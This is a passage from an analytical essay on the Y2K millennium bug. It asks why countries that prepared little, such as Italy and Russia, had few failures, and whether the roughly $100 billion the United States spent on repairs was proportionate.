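The Italian government clearly started late and spent very little, but the companies that ran the infrastructure had started earlier. At the end of 1998, before Bettinelli's committee had first met, the large electricity company Enel and the large oil and gas company Eni answered a questionnaire from the industry ministry. According to the Autorità per l'energia elettrica e il gas, the answers showed that their repair programmes were well advanced and that they were running tests and preparing emergency plans. The regulator knew much less about some 200 smaller electricity firms and 800 smaller gas firms, and it wrote its guidelines for them.

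Enel and Eni assessed their own readiness, as American utilities had done, but there are signs that other large Italian companies made repairs too. The insurer Unipol tested its entire system in a mainframe environment with the date set to 2000. It estimated that its conversion would cost about 2 billion lire, two-fifths of what the government wanted for its committee. The Irish Times' *Telecom Italia bills for 1900* reported that Telecom Italia had sent out a bill for the first two months of 1900 even though it had upgraded all its software.

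Officials also took precautions for the night itself. The Gazzetta Ufficiale (1999) lists a circular of 3 December on how to run a national decision centre for the date change. The Irish Times' *Italians unfazed by forecasts of millennium bug Armageddon* reported that Italy would cut air traffic to 80 per cent of normal, halt 48 long-distance trains just before midnight, and staff a control room in Rome with people from the ministries, the central bank and the utilities. Halting a train costs little, so it would hardly appear in any count of Y2K spending.

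Umpleby heard a different account at the conference of Y2K managers in January 2000. When the Italian coordinator began checking with key utilities, they replied, "It's been fixed." Umpleby's explanation was that multinational corporations had been working with the utilities and nobody had told the government. In his account, the government learned of Y2K from a United Nations conference in December 1998, which cannot be right if it had already set up a Y2K committee in August. The replies from Enel and Eni also suggest a simpler explanation, that the Italian utilities had largely fixed their own systems.

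Italy's total spending is harder to establish. In its final report, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem wrote that most analysts thought the United States had spent more per head than Italy, Spain or Russia, but it gave no figure for any of the three. Its first report had included estimates by Howard Rubin, a computer scientist at Hunter College in New York, who forecast that Italian software repairs would cost $34 billion. His forecast for the United States was $188 billion, nearly twice what the Commerce Department later estimated that the country had spent. Rubin also estimated that work was in progress on 77 per cent of Italian systems, against 83 per cent of American ones. If these estimates of progress were roughly right, Italy was behind the United States but had begun work on most of its systems.

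### Russia and South Korea

Experts disagreed about which countries were furthest behind. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem printed rankings by Gartner and Rubin in the same report, and called such data imprecise "at best". Gartner put Russia in its worst group and Italy and South Korea in its second-best. Rubin scored countries by how close they were to their own schedules, with 1.00 meaning on time. Russia scored 0.83, ahead of Italy (0.79) and South Korea (0.78) and close to the United States (0.87).

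According to Umpleby, engineers learned in the spring of 1999 that the systems monitoring nuclear reactors in Russia and Ukraine could not handle the date change. Without repairs, operators would have had to shut the reactors down. A reactor core stays hot for months after a shutdown and needs electric pumps to circulate cooling water. Coal, oil and gas plants could not produce enough power to cool the reactors and supply the population, so Russian policy was to supply the reactors first. That would have left people short of electricity in winter.

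The automatic systems in those other plants had Y2K faults too, but staff ran the plants by hand. American and European organisations worked with Russian and Ukrainian engineers to repair the essential equipment. Umpleby gives no figure for Russian spending, and it may well have been small. But a country that repaired its reactor monitoring and ran its power stations by hand does not belong in the "no protection" row of the table above. Manual operation also partly supports the sceptics, since plants with faulty automatic systems still produced electricity.

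South Korea's government organised early, although The Conversation names the country alongside Russia as one that people say got away with doing little. It set up a task force under its information ministry in February 1997, a year before Clinton created the President's council, and in April 1998 it added a council to monitor ten priority sectors, including finance, energy, communications and transport. The Korean dates come from a notice by the national budget office, 예산청's *컴퓨터 2000년 문제(Millenium Bug)관련 정부부문 예산소요 72억원*, which put the government's own Y2K budget needs at 7.2 billion won. Thirteen ministries and other state bodies had been given 3.1 billion won, a little over $2 million, for 1998.

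A sceptic could fairly cite these sums, which are tiny compared with the $8.5 billion the American federal government spent, but they leave out the banks, the manufacturers and most of the infrastructure, where an industrial country would have done most of its repairs. About an hour after midnight in Seoul, a network manager at Korea Telecom wrote to colleagues abroad that the major internet providers and telephone companies were working fine. Kim (1999), in *Y2K in Japan*, did not say what work had produced that result.

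The claim that countries "did little" is therefore much better supported for public money and publicity than for large companies. In Spain, another supposed laggard, institutions surveyed by the consultancy Cap Gemini raised their planned Y2K budgets from 22 to 99 per cent of a year's IT spending between April and October 1998. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem took this as a sign that Spanish managers had only just discovered the problem and were panicking.

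### Small firms that planned nothing

Small businesses are in some ways a better test, because a shop that did nothing can share a street, a power supply and a bank with one that repaired its computers. *U.S. Senate Y2K Report* (Apatow, 1999) reproduced long extracts from the committee's second report, published that September. One survey found that 28 per cent of small businesses planned to take no action, and nearly half of small and medium-sized businesses were waiting to see what happened. These firms reopened after New Year with whatever computers they had, and few reported trouble.

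Quiggin's view that small firms simply fixed things as they broke fits the evidence about the firms' own machines. Most of the merchants who double-charged customers had corrected the fault within three weeks.

A bank could not necessarily have managed with as little preparation as a small organisation. Robin Guenier's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that small organisations had simpler problems. They could write invoices by hand while somebody repaired the invoicing program. Guenier ran Taskforce 2000, a British body that had campaigned for Y2K repairs, so he was defending his own advice, but the point is sound. Small firms also relied on banks, telephone exchanges and power stations whose systems had been repaired. Two shops in one street shared these services, so comparing them shows how much difference a shop's own preparation made, but not what would have happened if the shared services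 had gone unrepaired.

"Planned no action" is also a poor guide to the state of a firm's computers by January. A shop that replaced its PC in 1999 because it was slow had dealt with Y2K by accident. A firm that told a survey in the summer that it would do nothing might have changed its mind by November. Young recalled in *Reflection on Y2K* that even companies that started late usually beat the deadline.

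### Quiggin's case and the lawsuits

Quiggin argued that non-English-speaking countries had responded slowly and without enthusiasm, and that Eastern Europe had almost entirely ignored Y2K because it had more pressing concerns. In November, Taskforce 2000 had advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. By the time midnight approached New York, Europe's computers had clearly not failed.

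He also explained why English-speaking countries had prepared so much more. Ideas spread faster between countries that share a language, and in countries with a common-law tradition, victims of a computer failure could sue an organisation that had not prepared. An American manager who waited for systems to fail before fixing them therefore ran a much greater legal risk than an Italian manager who did the same.

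This explanation matters for the natural experiment, though Quiggin did not use it that way. If countries prepared according to their fear of lawsuits rather than how exposed their computers were, then Italy and the United States are much more comparable, because their levels of preparation would differ almost entirely as a result of their legal histories.

The spending figures do not fit the lawsuit explanation very well. The International Y2K Cooperation Center compared Y2K spending in 50 countries, adjusting for how many automated systems each had. Sweden, which is neither English-speaking nor a common-law country, came first at $318. The Senate committee noted that some analysts thought Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per head as the United States. Slate cited this in a 2009 retrospective to argue that other countries had not all skimped. Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands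 are all rich and heavily computerised, which suggests that exposure had a good deal to do with who prepared. Lawsuits may still explain part of the difference between countries such as Britain and Italy.

### Less dependence on computers

The most common reply to the sceptics is that those who prepared less also had less at risk. Guenier said that developing countries, Russia and Eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it broke down. Quiggin accepted that this might be true of a very poor country with few computers, but called it absurd when applied to Italy.

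He was mostly right about Italy. The Italian energy regulator wrote that electricity and gas companies widely used computers and digital controls, and described the same kinds of control centre that worried American engineers. The Irish Times pointed to low internet use, 7.9 per cent of Italians against 39.3 per cent of Americans, but home internet use has little to do with how power stations operate.

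Quiggin added that countries that used computers widely but had modernised least should have had the most faults, because on the standard account the danger came from old mainframes and from programs written in the 1970s and 1980s. According to the extracts that Apatow reproduced, the economic forecasting group WEFA also listed ageing equipment among its six risk factors, and it expected the worst results where vulnerability was high and spending was low.

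This argument is strong for payroll, pensions and accounts, where old programs are likely to have two-digit years. It is weaker for power and water, because a power station old enough to have only mechanical or analogue controls is safer from date faults than one computerised in 1985. So a country with older technology could have had more faults in its offices and fewer in its infrastructure, and office faults are the ones people can quietly correct.

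### Patches, tools and multinational firms

The remaining replies depend on spillover. The Conversation argues that programmers issued software patches worldwide, so people who did not prepare "were protected thanks to the efforts of those who did". This must be true of many standard products, since a company in California that corrected its accounting package would also sell the corrected version in Naples.

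But a patch helps only those who install it, and the American merchants with the double charges had ignored an upgrade that was available for most of a year. A patch for standard software also cannot fix a program that an Italian bank wrote for itself. The reply is therefore strongest for firms that regularly bought new versions of standard software, and weak for large organisations with old programs of their own, which were expected to be the main problem.

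Better tools could repair those programs. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reported that in 1996 the expected repair cost was $1 to $2 per line of code on a business mainframe, and that forecasters expected it to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. But it fell to a few cents because automated tools became very good at finding and fixing dates. Repairing a program of 300,000 lines would cost $450,000 at $1.50 a line and $9,000 at three cents.

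Because the price of repairs fell, a country that spent a fiftieth as much per computer as another may have done far more than a fiftieth of the work. The centre's index ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, a ratio of 159 to 1. If Sweden had done all its work at the 1996 price and Bulgaria had waited until the price fell to three cents, Sweden would have paid 50 times as much for the same repairs and done only about three times as much work per system. That is an extreme case, since Sweden must have done much of its work later, and the price of testing did not fall at the same rate.

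The centre overstated the link when it said that national costs were "roughly proportional" to dependence on technology. Its index already adjusted for the number of automated systems, so proportional spending would have given every country about the same score.

Late starters also knew where to look for faults. Early on, nobody knew which parts of a telephone exchange or a chemical plant might contain a faulty chip. The centre wrote that serious risks turned out to be confined to a few situations, and that late starters did not have to repeat the search. Umpleby added that only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that balance loads in power grids, pipelines and water networks. A utility in Bulgaria could therefore learn from a few companies whether its equipment was faulty.

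Foreign aid can explain very little of why poorer countries had few Y2K failures. Rich countries gave them a little over $100 million for Y2K projects, and the World Bank lent another $169 million. Together that is less than 0.3 per cent of what the United States spent on its own preparations.

Multinational firms probably did more. According to Umpleby, they repaired systems in their foreign offices as they did at home, then worked with the suppliers they relied on. Shell ran technical training abroad and published information about vulnerable systems. This work would have protected the power stations and telephone companies that big firms used, though it is hard to see how it reached a provincial hospital or town hall.

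### Quiggin's answer to the free ride

Some defenders of the repairs said that the laggards had "piggybacked" on American work. One of Quiggin's two answers was that this idea contradicts the case for the original spending. The standard account held that every device needed checking, which meant an Italian engineer could not rely on an American's results. If the engineer could, much of the later checking in the United States, Britain and Australia was also unnecessary.

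One reply is that people had to search for date faults before they could learn that most of the searching was unnecessary. This argument excuses the work of 1997 much better than the work of late 1999, when the results of earlier searches were available to everyone.

His other answer was that if piggybacking worked, Australia should have done it too. This is hard to refute, because a country of Australia's size could have waited for American tools without much affecting their development. But not every country could have waited, because somebody had to write the tools and discover which controllers failed. The centre argued that the early starters were those who depended most on technology and could not risk waiting. Piggybacking may therefore have been cheaper for Australia, but that does not show that the United States could have avoided the expense.

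If Italy was safe because Americans had done the repairs, the danger was real and some of those repairs were worthwhile. Quiggin can still argue that there were too many of them, but he can't use Italy as evidence that the danger was slight.

### What surprised the committee

In September 1999, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem named China, Russia and Italy among its greatest concerns. In February 2000, it wrote that success in the United States was "not unexpected" but that the low level of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising". It offered four explanations for why other countries had so little disruption.

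The first explanation was that the committee had struggled to get accurate information about other countries and knew little about how far they had automated their power and telephone systems. The second was that it had underestimated how much repair work took place in the last two months of 1999. Countries that started late learned from the leaders and worked faster than anyone had thought possible, and many organisations set their computers' clocks back. The third was that the committee had underestimated the influence of multinational corporations on the countries where they operated. The fourth was that many countries had started so late that they could only make contingency plans, which worked better than expected. Companies switched to manual operation or kept extra staff available so they could deal with problems quickly.

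Poor information helps explain why the forecasts were wrong, but not why so little failed. The other three factors do help explain why so little failed, though the committee gave no figures for any of them.

Setting clocks back may be the most awkward of these explanations for the committee, which wrote that most fixes abroad were of this kind and would have to be replaced with permanent repairs. A machine set to 1972 will keep running through the night, but it will put the wrong date on everything it sends to other machines, so the method suits an isolated controller much better than a bank. If it really was the most common foreign repair, then many systems did have a date fault worth avoiding, and their owners avoided it at almost no cost.

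The committee's own report supported a fifth explanation, the low failure rate of embedded chips, but the committee mentioned it only when explaining the American result. A chip in a Russian pumping station was no more likely to fail than the same chip in Ohio, so the low rate would have meant fewer failures at New Year everywhere, with or without repairs.

Guenier's simpler explanation was that those who did little and escaped were lucky, like people without insurance whose houses do not burn down. But fires are rare, so most uninsured houses do not burn down in any given year. If each of five unprotected countries had independently faced an 80 per cent chance of disaster, the chance that all five would escape was 1 in 3,125. Luck can explain why one country, such as Italy, had little trouble, but if several did, either they were protected or the danger was smaller. Guenier conceded that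 the outcome did not fit the usual experience of big projects, and that perhaps companies had spent too much.

### Who said what before midnight

An explanation carries more weight if somebody gave it before the result was known. Some of these replies pass that test better than others.

| Reply | Before 1 January 2000 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Less dependence on computers | State Department inspectors suggested it for developing countries, and Rome's authorities for their own city | Guenier extended it to Russia and Eastern Europe |
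| Cheaper tools | Forecasters expected repairs to become more expensive | The International Y2K Cooperation Center reported the fall in cost |
| Multinational firms | American officials heard about their work privately in the autumn | The committee and Umpleby made it public |
| Late repairs | The centre forecast few serious disruptions from September | The committee said it had underestimated them |
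| Clocks set back | Engineers knew the method | The committee called it the most common foreign fix |
| Manual operation | The CIA's Gershwin said recovery times would depend on contingency plans | The committee said the plans worked better than expected |

The best-documented explanation for how less-prepared countries fared is that they depended less on computers. Congressional Digest's *International Readiness* (June 1999) said that many less developed countries relied less on automation and were used to unreliable infrastructure. In July, the State Department's inspectors, who had assessed 161 countries, told the Senate that low computerisation might reduce the risk of prolonged failures in the developing world. Shortly before New Year, The Independent reported that Rome's authorities were calling the city's backwardness an asset.

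The US Agency for International Development disagreed at the time, arguing that poor countries were more vulnerable because they had less money and fewer experts to repair whatever broke. Apatow reproduced its argument that people who dismissed the danger did not understand how little these countries had to spare. No country reported the long breakdowns that this argument implied, so the inspectors seem to have judged the risk better.

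The claim about late repairs also had some support in advance. From September 1999, the International Y2K Cooperation Center issued three reports predicting few or no serious disruptions. Around the rollover, the center said the world was mostly ready in all regions and sectors, according to E-Commerce Times. These forecasts were right, but the center also wrote that maintaining public confidence had become the "principal occupation" of Y2K teams in the last months of 1999, so it would probably have sounded reassuring in any case. The Senate committee's second report said that national coordinators at a United Nations meeting that summer had been more optimistic in public than in private.

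The evidence about multinationals is less direct. Umpleby wrote that American embassies questioned these companies in the autumn and learned that they were not very worried, because they had been working with local utilities. By November the government had decided not to place large stocks of emergency supplies abroad. That decision is consistent with what he heard, but he did not publish this explanation for it until 2001. By contrast, in February 1999 the Senate committee had imagined multinationals closing their operations in badly prepared countries and making matters worse.

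An explanation offered after the event can still be true. Using the same invented numbers, suppose that an unprepared country was equally likely to have had no spillover or enough to remove 70 per cent of its risk. After a quiet day, someone who was sure that the danger had been serious should raise their belief in spillover from 50 to 79 per cent, because spillover is the most likely way for an unprepared country to survive a serious danger. But the quiet day should also make people less confident that the danger was serious. Someone who began undecided should now put the probability that it was serious at only 33 per cent.

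### Records that could separate the explanations

Researchers could still test several of these explanations. Repairs leave invoices and dated changes in program files, so an Italian or Russian utility's archives could show whether it made repairs in 1998, in December 1999 or never. If operators set clocks back, some records from 2000 would carry an earlier year. Shift rosters and control-room logs would show how many plants ran by hand on the night of the rollover.

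To measure dependence properly, a researcher would have to count failures per thousand similar systems instead of per country. An Italian bank and an American bank with the same type of mainframe would be a better comparison than Italy and the United States. *An Empirical Study on Y2K settlement in Korean Business Firms* (1999) surveyed companies before the rollover on the state of their Y2K work. Asking the same companies about their failures afterwards would have given the kind of evidence that national comparisons lack.

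In the United States, only a quarter of counties and 37 per cent of emergency call centres reported that they were ready by June 1999. Some must still have been unfinished in January. They used similar equipment to their better-prepared neighbours, in the same language and under the same laws. Comparing the internal fault logs of both groups would therefore avoid most of the differences that make Italy hard to interpret, although both groups shared a repaired power grid.

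The failure counts are the weakest part of all these comparisons. The International Y2K Cooperation Center's index gives spending for 50 countries, but official reports of failures were far from complete. A researcher who compared spending with those reports would find almost no relationship, and could not tell whether preparation had made no difference or governments had not reported their failures.

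Engineers can use old software to test how much danger Italy faced. Where a company or museum has kept an unrepaired program from 1998, they can run it on an old or simulated machine and let the clock pass midnight on 31 December 1999. If most such programs from Italian utilities kept working, the danger was slight. If they stopped, something protected Italy, and researchers could look for it in the archives.

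## Whether the spending was proportionate

The United States could have paid too much to repair its programs even if Italy's unrepaired ones were dangerous. Quiggin concluded that organisations had wasted most of the money they spent specifically on Y2K compliance. Leon Kappelman, a professor of information systems who had worked on several Y2K technical committees, estimated in Slate that 80 to 90 per cent of it was well spent. Neither showed a calculation. Of the roughly $100 billion the United States spent, Quiggin's conclusion implies that more than $50 billion was wasted, and Kappelman's estimate implies $10 billion to $20 billion.

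### Adding up the bill

The usual figure for American Y2K spending comes from a Commerce Department study, *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), which started from two estimates. Federal Reserve analysts used company filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission to estimate spending of $65 billion for 1998 to 2000, including $50 billion by private companies. They thought their method probably understated business spending. The market research firm IDC surveyed about 2,200 organisations in early 1999 and put the total at $114 billion for 1995 to 2001, excluding legal fees and the cost of chips in equipment other than computers.

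Brown and Campbell put the total "in the neighborhood of $100 billion", or about $365 for every resident. In a footnote, they said they were confident it would reach at least $50 billion and thought it unlikely to pass $150 billion. Koskinen, the Senate committee and later journalists repeated the $100 billion figure without this range.

The federal share looks much more exact, but the figures rest on poor agency records. The White House's Office of Management and Budget put it at $8.34 billion in early 2000, slightly less than the $8.38 billion in the White House's *11th Quarterly Report*. In the U.S. Senate's *Joint Hearing on Federal Agency Y2K Spending* (1999), GAO's head, David Walker, testified that nine of the 24 largest agencies had not separately tracked their Y2K costs through 1998. Only seven said that all their figures were actual costs. Some agencies had also used emergency Y2K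 money to make up for cuts in their ordinary budgets, which had included work unrelated to Y2K.

Estimates of worldwide spending were much cruder. At a news conference on 1 January 2000, Koskinen put the total at $200 billion because he judged that the Commerce Department's figure was about half of what the world had spent (Nextgov, *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says*, 1999). The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem and Young cited larger totals from others.

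| Who made the estimate | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | about $100 billion | no estimate |
| Koskinen | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| IDC | $114 billion or $134 billion | $320 billion |
| Gartner | $150–225 billion | $300 billion |
| A Newsweek journalist | no estimate | $500 billion |

The estimates of Y2K spending partly covered different things. Some included only computing departments, and others may have added lawyers, factory equipment and managers' time. The committee did not explain why IDC's two figures for American spending differed by $20 billion.

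The cost estimates were also based on different methods. The Federal Reserve analysts added up what companies reported, but many early budgets were calculated by multiplying the number of lines of code by a price per line. Young wrote that published prices ranged from 50 cents to $3 a line, so a company with ten million lines could expect a bill of anywhere from $5 million to $30 million. He added that many companies found it almost impossible to track their costs in such detail afterwards. Koskinen called the early world estimates of $300 billion to $600 billion "pretty much guesses".

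### Old computers replaced early

Much of the money bought new equipment that organisations would soon have needed anyway. In the Office of International Information Programs' January 2000 interview *What Happened to Y2K?*, Koskinen said that many companies had decided to replace systems two or three years early. He thought this had happened in 20 to 25 per cent of cases in the federal government.

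Buying early costs much less than the price of the purchase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company replaces a $10 million system two years early and could otherwise have earned 7 per cent a year on the money. The cost of buying early is

$10 million − $10 million / 1.07² = $1.27 million

Attributing the whole purchase to Y2K would overstate Y2K's cost almost eightfold. The calculation slightly understates that cost, because the new system will also wear out two years sooner. Brown and Campbell accepted that some Y2K spending went to "shifting forward" investments of this kind, but they did not estimate how much, and the real cost of Y2K can't be known without that figure.

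Y2K also delayed other work, and none of the totals include those delays. Walker testified that the agency running Medicare had delayed all or part of seven provisions of a 1997 budget law because they required changes to computers it was repairing. The State Department froze new systems projects in September 1998.

### Quiggin's cheaper plan

Quiggin wanted a vigorous repair effort for mission-critical systems and a watchful policy of fix on failure for everything else. He pointed out that software had always been unreliable and that organisations had learned to live with it. Where failure was intolerable, engineers had normally built in an independent backup or made the machine fail safely, as a level-crossing barrier drops when it loses power.

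Brown and Campbell described the choice that a firm faces. Repairing in advance is worth the money if

cost of prevention < probability of failure × cost of failure

The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Payroll system | Grid control system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking and repairing in advance | $400,000 | $2 million |
| Chance of failure if nobody repairs it | 40% | 5% |
| Cost of a failure, including the repair | $600,000 | $500 million |
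| Expected cost of waiting | $240,000 | $25 million |
| Chance of failure at which prevention breaks even | 67% | 0.4% |

The payroll system is eight times as likely to fail as the grid, but its owner should wait, while the grid operator should repair at once. Real payroll programs may have been quite likely to fail. Koskinen said Los Angeles County had estimated that about 60 per cent of its systems would have stopped without repairs, leaving it unable to pay its staff. Even a 60 per cent chance of failure would raise the expected cost of waiting to only $360,000 in this example.

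Repairing systems only after they fail, known as fix on failure, can be cheap because most of the expense of Y2K lay in searching for faults and testing repairs. When a program breaks, its owner has a better idea of where to look. Brown and Campbell cited a survey in which about 10 per cent of businesses were already using this method for equipment with embedded chips. It only works if somebody notices the failure, and in Sheffield nobody identified the fault for nearly five months.

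Whether a company makes a repair also depends on how much of the cost of a failure it would bear. If the grid operator in the example would bear only $30 million of the $500 million, its own expected loss would be $1.5 million, less than the $2 million repair. It might then leave the fault alone and let its customers take the risk. Economists call the cost that falls on others an externality. It is a good reason for officials to press power companies to make repairs, but a much weaker reason to press every company to repair its payroll system.

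Quiggin was not consistent about which systems he would have repaired in advance. In one passage he included mission-critical systems generally, but in another he included only "a few" that had to be available continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation system. Under the narrower rule, a bank could have used fix on failure for its overnight accounting programs. Koskinen replied that major banks had millions of lines of code and had needed several years to repair them. This is a strong objection to the narrower rule, but it has little force against the broader one, under which banks would have repaired their main systems in advance too.

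### A queue for programmers

The payroll calculation holds only if a programmer is free when the system breaks. Brown and Campbell warned that many simultaneous failures "could overwhelm the capacity for fixes", so a decision that was sensible for one firm might be bad if thousands of firms made it.

Suppose that the $600,000 cost of a payroll failure consists of $200,000 for the repair and $200,000 for each of two weeks in which clerks pay everyone by hand. If 1,000 firms wait, 400 of them fail. Each needs one programmer for two weeks, but only 100 programmers are available. A quarter of the firms are running again after two weeks, and the others after four, six and eight, so the average delay is five weeks:

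average cost of failure = $200,000 + 5 × $200,000 = $1.2 million

expected cost of waiting = 0.4 × $1.2 million = $480,000

This is more than the $400,000 cost of prevention, so the firms should now repair in advance, though not all of them have to. If enough do, the queue becomes short and waiting is again cheaper for the rest.

There was some reason to fear such a queue. Brown and Campbell reported that the railway company Union Pacific expected to need 200,000 hours of work, or 100 people for a year, to convert 12 million lines of code. Koskinen had worried about a shortage of programmers when he took the job, and said afterwards that it never appeared. But organisations had spread the work over about four years, so the lack of a shortage is weak evidence of what would have happened if they had all needed help at once in January 2000.

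However, a company that waits has to repair only the programs that break. Gartner also expected failures to be spread over several years, which would have made the queue for repairs much shorter. The objection to waiting is strongest for the core systems of large organisations, where many programs might have broken together and each day of delay would have been expensive. It is weak for machines such as the post office computers that printed the wrong date on receipts, because their owners could wait for repairs.

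### How much was left to save in 1999

Quiggin argued that the evidence available early in 1999 should have been enough to justify switching to fix on failure. IDC's yearly estimates of US Y2K spending, published by Brown and Campbell, show how much the switch could still have saved at that point.

| Year | Spending, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.6 |
| 1996 | 15.5 |
| 1997 | 27.3 |
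| 1998 | 31.9 |
| 1999 | 28.9 |
| 2000 | 5.2 |
| 2001 | 0.6 |

By the end of 1998, American organisations had spent $79.3 billion, or 70 per cent of the total. Switching to fix on failure on 1 January 1999 could have saved at most $34.7 billion, or 30 per cent. Quiggin called the evidence decisive only by the middle of that year. If spending was even through 1999, switching then could have saved about $20 billion, or 18 per cent. Either saving would have been smaller in practice, because Quiggin would still have repaired the critical systems and organisations would have had to pay for failures elsewhere. The search for faulty embedded chips was probably the best place to save, since engineers had greatly overestimated how many would fail.

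So organisations had spent most of the money before the evidence from 1999 existed. Quiggin may still be right that, in hindsight, they wasted most of it. But they could have saved only a much smaller part by acting on that evidence, not far from the 10 to 20 per cent that Kappelman thought had been badly spent.

Quiggin was sure that programs had been getting leap years wrong since the 1960s, and nobody had reported a serious problem. This was a reason to doubt a catastrophe as early as 1996, but not a very strong one, because a program that overlooks 29 February may need only one correction to its date, while a program that reads 00 as 1900 keeps getting ages and interest wrong until somebody repairs it.

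### Blame, credit and lawsuits

Quiggin argued that the overspending occurred because managers had much more to lose from doing too little than from doing too much. A manager who recommended fixing systems only after they failed would get modest credit for saving money, but might take the blame for any breakdown attributed to Y2K. A manager who recommended repairing everything ran little risk, because a quiet New Year would look like proof that the repairs had worked.

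Two of the people in charge of the American effort described the same pressure without drawing his conclusion. Koskinen said that no company head could have defended a major failure in January 2000 by saying, "Look how much money I saved by not fixing it right." Bennett opened the June 1999 hearing on federal spending by noting that some people likened questioning Y2K costs to asking a firefighter about the use of water on a burning building, and he partly agreed. The hearing was held to oversee the spending, and estimates of the federal cost had risen from $2.3 billion to $8.7 billion in a little over two years.

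Quiggin argued that the fear of lawsuits made this imbalance worse. Jurors could easily understand the date fault, and American juries had been very unsympathetic to organisations that ignored a known risk. He thought a lawsuit against a company whose systems failed after it skipped the repairs was "virtually guaranteed of success", while companies that overspent had little to fear. Young's experience supports this, as some companies did not begin in earnest until their directors learned that they could be personally liable for failing to prepare properly.

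Young recalled industry projections that legal bills after the rollover would be twice the cost of the repairs, but by July 2000 he thought those bills would probably never materialise. The Y2K Act could have made little difference to what companies spent out of fear of lawsuits, because they had spent most of the money before it became law in July 1999.

Quiggin thought that consultants had taken advantage of a concern that was already well developed, rather than inventing the scare for profit. He also noticed that people who predicted the end of civilisation had made full repair look like the moderate position, with fix on failure as the opposite extreme. He proposed an official sceptic, like the devil's advocate who once argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. He doubted that even this would have prevented excessive spending on Y2K, but thought it might have reduced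 the total.

### Firms that spent their own money

Private companies are the obvious test of this account, because their owners want the money back. At the House of Representatives' last hearing on Y2K, Stephen Horn argued that listed companies "could not afford to squander hundreds of millions of dollars" and that their boards would not have permitted it, according to Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000). Koskinen agreed that salesmen could not fool the people who ran the largest American companies. In *Execs back Y2K spending all the way*, Hoffman and King (2000) asked a dozen board-level executives and computing professionals whether too much had been spent, and they answered with an emphatic no.

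The interviews are weak evidence because the people interviewed had a stake in defending what their companies had done. Horn's argument is better, but Quiggin was writing about managers, and managers in private companies also spend other people's money. An executive who approves $100 million of needless repairs loses very little of it personally, but may lose the job for skipping a necessary repair.

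Rising budgets also do not show that the spending was proportionate. The first report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem listed companies that had raised their cost estimates. AT&T's, for example, rose from $300 million to $900 million, and McDonald's rose from $8 million to $30 million. Koskinen thought budgets had grown because experts kept discovering how difficult the work was. That is probably true, but companies may have made difficult repairs to systems they could safely have left alone.

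Brown and Campbell thought firms in competitive markets had a reason to accept some risk, because those firms could not easily pass their Y2K costs on to customers. In industries with only a few large firms, they expected each firm to try to find out what the others were spending and copy them. That weakens Horn's argument, because boards that copy one another have not each judged the danger for themselves.

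Regulated monopolies could often pass the cost on to customers and would be in serious trouble if they failed, so they had strong reason to fix everything. Bell Atlantic, which ran local telephone networks, spent close to $400 million. Nextgov (1999) quoted a Bell Atlantic executive who denied that the concern was hype and said the company's tests had found "some serious issues".

Small businesses run by their owners are the best test of Quiggin's account, because the owner keeps any money saved and has no superior to please. Many of these owners planned to do nothing about Y2K, as the account predicts, but they also had simpler computers, which may also explain their choice.

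### The case for the full effort

Officials who defended the spending usually compared it with doing nothing. When the Commerce Department published its estimate, Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999) quoted Commerce Secretary William Daley as saying that the potential cost of "not doing anything" was far greater. Koskinen said that if everyone had stopped work in early 1998, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January 2000. The Senate committee based its verdict on the same comparison.

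Quiggin could still be right even if all of this is true. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the repairs cost $100 billion and prevented $300 billion of damage. The effort as a whole was then a bargain. But if the first $50 billion prevented $290 billion of that damage, the other $50 billion prevented only $10 billion and was mostly wasted. Koskinen addressed this point once, saying that no bank, power company or telephone company he knew thought it could have done just as well on half the money. The case for full repair was strongest in these organisations, so their view is weak evidence about the rest of the economy.

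Kappelman's estimate is more useful because he conceded that some of the money had been wasted. He said that organisations had replaced things that did not need replacing, and that some had used Y2K as an opportunity to upgrade when repair would have been better. But Slate gave no method for his estimate of 80 to 90 per cent and called it a guess.

The side benefits are easier to document than to price. Many organisations made their first complete inventory of their computers and programs, and others wrote the first documentation for old systems. The Customs Service decided to manage its other computer projects with the discipline it had learned from Y2K. Harris Miller, head of a computing industry trade association, told Computerworld that many companies had eliminated and consolidated programs. These gains are real, but a company that wanted an inventory could have bought one for much less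 than a Y2K project. Subtracting early equipment purchases from the cost of Y2K and also listing the equipment as a benefit would count it twice.

Slate reported that "some experts" thought systems built for Y2K had helped to keep New York's communications running after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, but it did not name the experts or the systems. It also quoted the official commission on the attacks, which wrote that the government had seemed "to be acting in concert" in the last weeks of December 1999. The commission was describing the response to terrorist plots timed for the millennium, so the quotation is poor evidence that repairing computers helped.

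The economists Devashish Mitra and Priya Ranjan, cited in Slate, argued that the Y2K repairs also led American companies to India in search of cheap programmers, and that the companies kept sending work there after the repairs were finished. This saved the companies money, but programmers who feared for their jobs were unlikely to see it as a benefit.

### The missing evaluation

No government seems to have worked out whether the money was well spent. Australia officially estimated its national spending at A$12 billion, and Quiggin found that the only official account of it was a 17-page report with a press release. He suspected that the estimate was too high, because the federal government had been more systematic than anyone else and had set aside only A$530 million for its own repairs. In the United States, the final report of the President's council was about 30 pages long without its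 appendices and mostly described the council's activities.

Congress came closest to publicly asking whether the spending was proportionate when the House called its last hearing *did the world overreact, and what did we learn?*, according to the catalogue entry for the U.S. House of Representatives' *Year 2000 computer problem* (2000). "Was that money well spent? Of course it was," said Horn, who chaired the hearing, in Government Executive's *House bids adieu to the Y2K problem* (2000).

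Slate wrote in 2009 that no government, private or academic body had looked into the matter since the Senate committee's final report. This overlooked Quiggin's 2005 article, though that article did not estimate the losses the repairs had prevented. Twenty years after the rollover, the historian Zachary Loeb defended the effort in Newsday but thought it impossible to say that every cent had been well spent.

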